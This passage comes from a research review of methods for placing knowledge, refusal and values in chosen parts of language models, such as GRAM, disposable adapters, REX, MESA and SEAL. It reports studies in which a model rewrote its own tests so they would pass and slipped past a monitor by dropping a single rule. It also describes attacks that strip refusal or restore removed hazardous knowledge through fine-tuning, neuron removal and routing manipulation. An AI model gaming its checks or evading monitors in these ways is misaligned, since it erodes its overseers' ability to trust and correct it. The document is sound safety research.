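- On general text, the core is on and learns. With a set probability, one random module is also on and learns, so that the core gets used to working with or without modules.
- On text about a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module are on. The module always learns, and the core and other shared weights learn only with a set probability.

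The second probability controls how strictly the subject stays in its module. At zero, the shared weights would learn nothing from labelled virology text, but the module might be too small to learn the subject well on its own. In the main experiment on real data, this probability was 0.5, so about half of the virology batches also updated the shared weights.

### What the scores measure

Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio instead of the loss, because the last small improvements in loss take a large share of training:

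compute ratio = (steps the baseline needed to reach this loss) / (steps the baseline needed to reach its own final loss)

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. Suppose its loss after s steps is 2 + 10/√s. The loss falls to 2.2 after 2,500 steps and to 2.1 after 10,000, when training ends. Another model with a loss of 2.2 then has a compute ratio of 0.25, because the baseline reached that loss in a quarter of its training steps. The two models' final losses differ by only 0.1.

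In a test on synthetic children's stories, a GRAM model of 26 million parameters had separate modules for four of the 48 story topics. With a topic's module on, it averaged 0.95 on that topic, compared with 0.96 for models whose training data included the topic but not the other three. In one configuration, a switched-off topic scored 0.61 under GRAM and 0.65 under filtering. A score of 0.61 means the model still predicts such stories as well as the baseline did after 61 percent of its training, presumably because stories consist mostly of ordinary English.

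The team then trained 800-million-parameter models on general text and a small amount of text about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to separately filtered models, with a fifth of their combined training compute. LoRA adapters added to a model pretrained only on general text also came close. So when the labels were complete, choosing the location before pretraining had little advantage over adding the restricted subjects afterwards.

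When half the data had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on subjects it was meant to lack, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. GRAM trained the core and all the modules together on unlabelled text, so the relevant module could absorb it. However, the labels were missing at random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss subtler documents more often.

### Relearning and scale

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between retained and removed subjects, measured relative to a baseline of the same size, widened as the models grew. However, the two largest sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on virology with its virology module on. Roland and colleagues also point out that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better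 than smaller ones at the subjects they are meant to lack.

To test whether the knowledge was gone, the team fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences about a removed subject, around half a million tokens, and recorded the lowest loss it reached. Larger models recovered less of the knowledge. But the attack was the same size for every model, while larger models had more original training data. Based on the proportions in the study, half a million tokens is about a fifth of the virology text available to the smallest baseline and about 0.2 percent of that available to the largest. Resistance would therefore seem to rise with scale even if a determined attacker found larger models no harder to attack, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover more.

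Matching a filtered model may also be a modest standard. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical text from the pretraining data of a 1-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on only 0.10 million tokens of PubMed articles, the model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. A model trained during pretraining to predict medical text poorly needed 2.09 million tokens, though this method did not assign medical knowledge to any location. The recovery may look faster than it was, because the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and had no special practice with PubMed's style. Shilov and colleagues report much larger token counts, but their baseline had trained directly on the target data, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

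### Why a value is harder to isolate than a subject

Virology appears mostly in text about virology and has a recognisable vocabulary. Roland and colleagues found that deleting a module raised the loss mainly on a small set of specialist words. Honesty, by contrast, has no vocabulary of its own and applies to medicine, programming and small talk alike. One document usually contains both facts and an attitude to them, so if a developer routed honest medical advice to an "honesty" block, the block would learn medicine too.

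Developers isolate dangerous knowledge so that they can delete it, but they would want honesty to stay active on every topic. GRAM gives some reason for optimism, because its four modules worked together when all were on, even though that combination never occurred in training on labelled data. LoRA adapters interfered with each other in the same test. But modules for different subjects rarely need to affect the same sentence, while an honesty module would have to affect nearly every sentence. If a developer published the weights, users could also remove honesty by deleting its module.

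Isolating a bad disposition is closer to what these methods already do, but deleting it doesn't determine what the model does instead. Nadaf's test of blocked weight updates also suggests that a reserved block might learn only to switch on a persona stored elsewhere. Deleting the block would remove that switch, but later training could build another. Routing from the start of pretraining could in principle confine the persona itself, but pretraining text contains many villains, liars and people quoting them, and a developer would have to decide which passages to label.

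### Attempts to isolate reward hacking and sycophancy

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate dispositions in models that had already finished pretraining. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They froze the original weights and added two adapters, one of them disposable. A monitor checked each attempt for cheating. Flagged attempts updated only the disposable adapter, and all others updated both. Some training used only the other adapter, to prepare it for deployment without the disposable one.

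In one experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and also wrote the test that would check its answer. The monitor could detect a test rewritten to pass everything, but not one that dropped a single rule. Penalising flagged attempts taught the model to drop a rule in about 26 percent of attempts. With routing, the complete model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts, and deleting the disposable adapter reduced this almost to zero. Without the adapter, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training when tested on a version where cheating was impossible.

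Of these experiments, this one comes closest to storing a disposition in a chosen place and removing it. It does not show that deletion removes kinds of cheating the monitor missed, because those never became common during training. Once a model gets full marks from one trick, training puts little pressure on it to find another. Better evidence comes from six toy tasks with a much smaller model. In some of them, the model used both detectable and undetectable tricks, and deletion reduced both. For the toy tasks, however, Ward and colleagues also penalised flagged answers while training the deployed adapter.

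They then applied supervised fine-tuning to Qwen3-32B, using programming attempts, half of which involved cheating. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the routed model did not cheat on any of the 99 test tasks, while the original model cheated on about 30 percent. The original weights were frozen, so deleting an adapter cannot explain why the model cheated less than it had before training. The deployed adapter must have learned something that discouraged cheating. Without the prompt, most methods kept the cheating rate below about 5 percent, and an unrouted version solved more tasks honestly than the routed one.

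Ward and colleagues report several ways the method can fail. The disposable adapter may learn useful skills, which are lost when it is discarded. A model may cheat in every attempt, leaving no honest ones to learn from. The adapter may also fail to generalise from detected cheating to other kinds of cheating. Performance on two of the toy tasks fell to almost nothing without the extra training of the deployed adapter. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, because gradient sizes separated the two adapters less clearly than they separated reserved from general weights in Shilov and colleagues' model.

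In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) place the unwanted trait in a removable adapter before the main training begins. They train a LoRA adapter on the trait alone, freeze it, and leave it attached while a second adapter learns from data that mixes wanted and unwanted traits. Because the frozen adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. They then discard the frozen adapter. In one setup, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment. Other setups targeted sycophancy and hate speech.

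Averaged over nine setups, these adapters gave a better balance between the two traits than four alternatives did, but the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods firmly. Versions that preserved more of the wanted trait generally suppressed less of the unwanted one. With some versions, certain prompts could still bring out the unwanted trait, although this happened much less with the simplest version than after training with a prompt requesting the trait.

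### What later training might do to a reserved block

No published study seems to have reserved a location for a value during pretraining. Tice and colleagues changed a model's tendencies through its pretraining text, but did not control where the model stored them. Researchers could do both by routing stories about AI systems that decline harmful requests to a reserved block. A control model would have a block trained on unrelated stories, and both models would then receive ordinary safety fine-tuning without masks. If deleting the block removed far more refusals from the first model than from the control, fine-tuning would have written to a location the developer chose. This would be strong causal evidence for the reuse hypothesis. The harmful test requests should cover topics absent from the stories, because a block that affected refusals only on familiar topics would hold something narrower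 than a value.

The gradient argument gives some reason to expect this result, but fine-tuning could still store the same behaviour in other weights, or later training could bypass the block, as seems to have happened when Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for refusal. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning and preference training would strengthen or erode the separation that GRAM creates. The AI company Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* avoids part of the problem by applying masks to a finished MoE model, though it too isolates hazardous knowledge.

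Later training may be especially likely to change a model's values, because that is one of its purposes. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of training a model on documents about misaligned AI between pretraining and fine-tuning. The documents made the model less aligned in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason.

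## Can developers choose a location in a model that is already trained?

Most developers start from a network that has finished pretraining, so it is too late to use gradient masking to shape what each part learns first. They can still choose which parts to train next, and in an MoE model they can also add or delete experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses these options to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Other teams have used them to add refusals, which must stay in the model and keep working under attack.

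### Moving knowledge into removable experts

REX, a method by Jin and colleagues, starts with the experts used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. For each expert, the researchers took the share of tokens routed to it in a biosecurity or cybersecurity corpus and subtracted its share in educational web pages. This kind of comparison mostly finds topic experts, which is a problem when searching for refusal but suits REX. In each layer, the researchers copied the eight experts with the largest differences, along with the router weights that select them, and scaled down the originals.

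They then continued training on both kinds of text. Only hazardous text could update the copies, and only general text could update the original experts. The router could not select a copy for general text. Extra penalties trained the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and other tokens elsewhere. Finally, they deleted the copies and cleaned up the rest of the model with a light version of RMU, which disrupts internal representations of a subject.

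In four of the six combinations of model and subject, the copied experts had a learning rate of zero during relocation, so they kept the knowledge that the originals had gained in pretraining. Training changed the originals and the routing around the copies. REX therefore depends on pretraining having already concentrated much of the model's knowledge of the subject in certain experts.

The table follows Qwen3.5-35B-A3B through the biology version of the procedure. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and guessing scores 25 percent.

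| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| After relocation, copies attached | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| After relocation, copies deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| After cleanup, copies deleted | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| After cleanup, copies put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

The main result comes from comparing the last two rows, where WMDP-Bio drops by 48.4 points and MMLU by less than 3. Putting the copies back restored nearly all the knowledge, so they are enough to supply it in the sense of the transplant test. The knowledge was also stored elsewhere, since deleting the copies before the cleanup removed only 18.9 points. The public version of the model also scores 5.2 points below the original on MMLU. Across the three models tested, more than half of this loss came from biology and health questions.

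The cleanup alone, applied to the original model, lowered WMDP-Bio to 41.6 percent and left MMLU at 81.8. Adding relocation lowered the hazardous-knowledge score, WMDP-Bio, by another 9 points and the general-knowledge score, MMLU, by nearly 5. A control in another model, Intern-S2, shows that the choice of experts mattered. Deleting the copies lowered WMDP-Bio from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9.

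### What later training brings back

The advantage of REX is clearer after further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life sciences removed. Scores on WMDP-Bio rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent with RMU, the strongest baseline before this training, but only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent with REX.

To get this result, the researchers put the copies back, fine-tuned the model without gradient masks, and then deleted the copies again. The router still sent biology-related tokens to the copies, which probably absorbed many of the related updates. When the model was fine-tuned without the copies, it reached 63.0 percent. Ordinary training can therefore keep writing to a location that a developer has set aside, at least for knowledge.

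The 63.0 percent figure is more relevant to someone who downloads the public model, because the developer keeps the copies. That is still well below the 78.8 percent that the model with cleanup alone reached after the same training. But the experiment left out biology text, which someone who wanted the knowledge back would train on. REX was also less robust in Intern-S2, where the score rose from 29.6 to 55.0 percent even with the copies attached during training.

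### Choosing experts by cost

Refusal has to stay in the released model, so a developer who trains existing experts to refuse must avoid damaging the experts' other functions. To address this problem, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, ranked experts separately by how often the router selects them on safety prompts and on general prompts. They then fine-tuned groups from the top and bottom of each ranking.

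Training the experts most active on safety prompts did little damage, but it improved safety no more than training other groups did, and sometimes less. Sun and colleagues suggest that these experts were already well trained for safety. Training rarely used experts damaged general abilities. The researchers therefore favoured experts just below the top, and expressed this preference as a cost:

C(f) = 1 / [(f + α)(100 − f)²]

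Here f is an expert's percentile rank by use on a mixture of safety and general prompts, with 0 for the most used. The constant α is 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. At α = 20, the penalty is lowest for the expert at percentile 20. It is 1.28 times as high for the most used expert, 1.46 times as high at percentile 50, and 23 times as high at percentile 90. The "middle" group therefore consists of fairly heavily used experts, and the formula mainly rules out rarely used ones.

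Cost is only part of the selection. Sun and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for redistributing a quantity as cheaply as possible, with a penalty for departing from the model's existing routing. If Pᵢ is expert i's existing share of use, the calculation starts from the weight

Kᵢ = Pᵢ exp(−Cᵢ/ε)

and then rescales the weights to meet fixed totals. Suppose expert A has 10 percent of the use and a cost of 1.28, while expert B has 4 percent and a cost of 1. At ε = 1, A gets about twice B's weight because it is busier. At ε = 0.1, B gets 6.6 times A's weight because it is cheaper. The constant ε therefore decides how far the method follows the pretrained routing.

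MESA fine-tunes the highest-ranked 15 percent of experts in DeepSeek and 10 percent in Qwen. It also trains the router to use low-cost experts more on safety prompts and to keep its original routing on general prompts.

### What the two theorems assume

Sun and colleagues support their cost function with two theorems about rarely used experts. One concerns the router. If p is the probability that the router gives an expert, the theorem says that shifting the routing towards it by a fixed amount needs a weight change of at least

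constant / √p

The proof uses the Fisher matrix. For a softmax router, sensitivity to an expert's score is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. By this formula, an expert with probability 0.0001 needs a change ten times as large as an expert with probability 0.01.

The proof assumes a small change, but bringing a dormant expert into regular use is a large one. We can calculate the required increase in the expert's score directly from the softmax. Raising the expert's probability to 0.1 takes a score increase of 2.4 if the probability starts at 0.01 and 7.0 if it starts at 0.0001, about three times as much. Sun and colleagues also derive a logarithmic bound like this, but they treat the square-root bound as dominant. Rare experts are harder to activate, though probably by less than the theorem suggests.

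The other theorem limits the damage to general abilities from changing an expert's weights by Δθ:

expected damage ≤ ½‖Δθ‖² p̄Λ

Here p̄ is the expert's average use and Λ is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to its weights. Low use alone would make the damage smaller. The researchers assume Λ grows like p̄^(−γ) with γ greater than 1, reasoning that rarely used experts have had little training. With γ = 2, cutting use from 10 percent to 1 percent raises p̄Λ from 10 to 100. With γ = 0.5, the same cut lowers it from 0.32 to 0.10.

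So the conclusion comes from the assumption about γ. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on damage, so the actual damage could be small even when the limit is high. The fine-tuning tests on groups of experts are better evidence that changing rarely used experts does damage.

### How much the choice of experts contributed

In the table, safety is the score on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, and mathematics is accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level problems. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, used here to update the whole model.

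| Training | DeepSeek, safety | DeepSeek, mathematics | Qwen, safety | Qwen, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.40% | 55.95% | 75.30% | 96.66% |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 77.70% | 16.15% | 95.00% | 65.58% |
| GRPO | 44.10% | 59.06% | 94.40% | 96.36% |
| MESA without its routing penalty | 83.05% | 61.00% | 92.40% | 49.20% |
| MESA | 90.90% | 66.11% | 97.65% | 96.44% |

(The paper's introduction attributes the 90.90 percent to a different jailbreak test, Strata, but its tables give 95.00 percent there.)

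In DeepSeek, the choice of experts to train strongly affected accuracy in mathematics. Training all of them left accuracy at 9.40 percent, compared with 61.00 percent for MESA's selection. A simple rule that picked middle-ranked experts reached 59.00 percent, so MESA's use of optimal transport added little to this score.

In Qwen, by contrast, training MESA's selected experts without the routing penalty cut accuracy in mathematics to about half its original level, and adding the penalty restored nearly all of it. GRPO came close to MESA in both columns without selecting any experts. In this model, keeping the original routing on general prompts protected accuracy in mathematics more than the choice of experts did.

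### Two meanings of "critical"

Sun and colleagues found little benefit in training the most safety-critical experts, while Liang and colleagues advise developers to train them. The two teams define "critical" differently. Sun and colleagues call an expert safety-critical if the router selects it often on safety prompts. Liang and colleagues use the term for an expert that the router selects more often on successful jailbreaks than on refused versions of the same requests.

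Suppose expert A is active on half of all harmful requests, whether or not the model refuses them. It ranks near the top for MESA, but its RASA score is 0. Expert B is active on 5 percent of refused requests and 25 percent of successful jailbreaks. Its RASA score is 0.2, but it may rank only in the middle for MESA. Expert A may already help the model refuse, while expert B may help jailbreaks succeed, so developers can follow both papers' advice at once.

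*SAFEx* (2025) instead chooses experts that a repeated selection procedure identifies consistently. It divides them into functional groups, one of which specializes in detecting harmful content. Whether the three sets overlap has to be tested, because sharing the label "safety-critical" is not evidence that they do.

### Training the expert that every token uses

A developer can avoid choosing among routed experts by training the shared ones. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) added LoRA updates to the shared experts of four models and trained them on about 41,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The updates were at most 0.25 percent of each model's parameters. A shared expert processes every token, so a prompt cannot make the model bypass it.

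The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. In the harmful fine-tuning attack, the attacker trained the model on 300 harmful examples. In the neuron removal attack, the attacker silenced routed-expert neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, then sent plain harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Harmful fine-tuning | Routed neurons removed |
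|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% | 39.4% → 14.8% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% | 74.2% → 13.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% | 48.0% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% | 5.9% → 13.2% |

SEAL worked well against plain harmful requests but less well against jailbreaks, and harmful fine-tuning still defeated it about half the time or more. In Qwen3.5, SEAL made the model more vulnerable to the removal of routed neurons. Meng and colleagues point to the small size of Qwen3.5's shared expert, which has 512 neurons per layer compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5. They also suspect that training the shared expert disturbed the routing. This can happen even with a frozen router, because the shared expert's output changes the vectors that later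 routers receive.

Size may not fully explain the results, because SEAL also raised the attack's success rate in GLM, from 58.2 to 62.1 percent, when the attacker combined neuron removal with jailbreaks. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that architecture affects where a developer can usefully put refusal. SEAL needs a shared expert, which is large in one model and tiny in another, so it cannot work in a model like Mixtral, which has none.

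Meng and colleagues also compared shared and routed experts within Qwen1.5, using a variant of SEAL that protects neurons already linked to safety. Three routed experts had about as many trainable parameters as the shared ones.

| Experts trained | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, neurons removed from all experts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 26.3% | 66.4% |
| 3 routed | 22.2% | 25.9% | 66.0% |
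| 10 routed | 18.8% | 27.0% | 63.7% |
| Shared | 13.1% | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Shared and 3 routed | 8.2% | 4.8% | 61.8% |

Training the shared experts worked better than training ten routed experts, even though the routed experts had four to five times as many trainable parameters. This fits the gradient argument, since every token trains the shared experts. During training, the shared experts also learned to separate safe from unsafe answers by a wider margin, 5.3 compared with 3.3 for three routed experts.

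Training both the shared and the routed experts protected best against harmful requests, especially after neuron removal. Adding ten routed experts instead of three brought no further gain, so the number of trained parameters alone does not explain the result. However, training only the shared experts worked better against jailbreaks. Spreading refusal over more experts made it harder to remove from this model, but did not make the model better at recognising disguised requests.

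### The case for keeping safety in one place

If refusal is stored in a few known experts, a developer can inspect them after each update and restore them if they have changed. Liang and colleagues transplanted RASA's trained experts, which suggests that this is feasible. But an attacker who has the weights from before and after that training can put the old experts back.

Inspecting a chosen location could also give false reassurance. In Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment, fine-tuning defeated refusal without changing the frozen weights, so an auditor who checked only those weights would have missed the failure. Auditors would still have to test the model's behaviour. Knowing the location would mainly help them find the cause after a test had failed.

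Training fewer parts should also interfere less with other skills, but it doesn't guarantee this if the routing can change. SEAL lowered the average score on five general tests by less than one percentage point, and low-rank updates to the middle layers preserved reasoning in dense models. However, the unconstrained version of MESA trained only a tenth of the experts in Qwen and still badly damaged the model's mathematical ability.

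### The case for spreading it

*SAFEx* uses the term "positional vulnerability" for a model's dependence on specific experts for safe behaviour. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is at least 2. If one expert supplies a signal of 4, deleting that expert ends refusal. If eight experts supply 0.5 each, deleting three leaves 2.5, and the model still refuses. But fine-tuning can weaken all eight at once, and reducing each to 0.2 leaves 1.6, which is too low for refusal. Spreading refusal across experts should therefore help more against attacks that remove parts of the network than against attacks that retrain all of it.

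*No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes using dropout, which switches off neurons at random, during safety training to spread refusal over neurons. If the refusal loss is convex, dropout raises the loss more when the refusal signal comes from a few strong neurons. If neuron i contributes cᵢ, the increase is roughly proportional to Σcᵢ². One neuron contributing 4 gives 16, while four neurons contributing 1 each give 4, so training favours the second arrangement. In Qwen2.5-7B, other neurons took over after an attacker had located and removed refusal neurons in two successive rounds. The varied refusal openings that Labunets tested had a similar effect.

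Sun and colleagues tested MESA, which spreads safety across experts in an MoE model, by disabling the five or ten experts most active on safety prompts. The MESA-trained model usually kept more of its safety than the original model or one trained with *SAFEx*, which strengthens the experts it identifies. The comparison with *SAFEx* also reflects the amount of training, because *SAFEx* used low-rank updates to a small set of experts while MESA updated all the weights of a larger set.

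They then used an attack that changes the routing token by token. It succeeded 15.38 percent of the time against the *SAFEx* version, but never against MESA or ordinary safety tuning of the whole model. This test is therefore no evidence that MESA's choice of experts makes refusal harder to bypass than ordinary tuning does. MESA's advantage over ordinary tuning is that it preserves other skills.

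Full fine-tuning did much worse than RASA against the routing attack that Liang and colleagues ran on a different model. Their attack optimised prompt wording to avoid the trained experts, instead of changing the routing directly. Resistance to one routing attack is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to another.

### Removing a capability or keeping a safeguard

The choice depends on who will have a copy of that part of the model. REX benefits from concentration because the developer deletes the hazardous experts before release, so the public never receives them. Refusal has to remain in the released model, and concentrating it in an open model leaves attackers with fewer parts to disable. If users can reach a model only through a developer's service, they cannot delete experts, so a shared expert that processes every prompt is a reasonable place to strengthen refusal.

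For open models, training shared and routed experts together has the best support so far, but the evidence comes from only one model and mainly from plain harmful requests. None of these methods makes refusal reliably resistant to harmful fine-tuning. The general tests used for MESA and SEAL do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the gains could come from refusing too much.

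These methods were designed for hazardous knowledge and refusal, and broader values may need a different location. Honesty applies to every topic, so a shared expert is a more natural place for it than a group of topic experts. Researchers could test this by training three copies of one model on the same examples of honest answers, with equally large updates to the shared experts in one copy, a few routed experts in another, and many routed experts in the third. They would first make sure the copies are equally honest on unfamiliar topics, then compare how much of that honesty remains after they remove experts, change the routing, or fine-tune the copies on something else.
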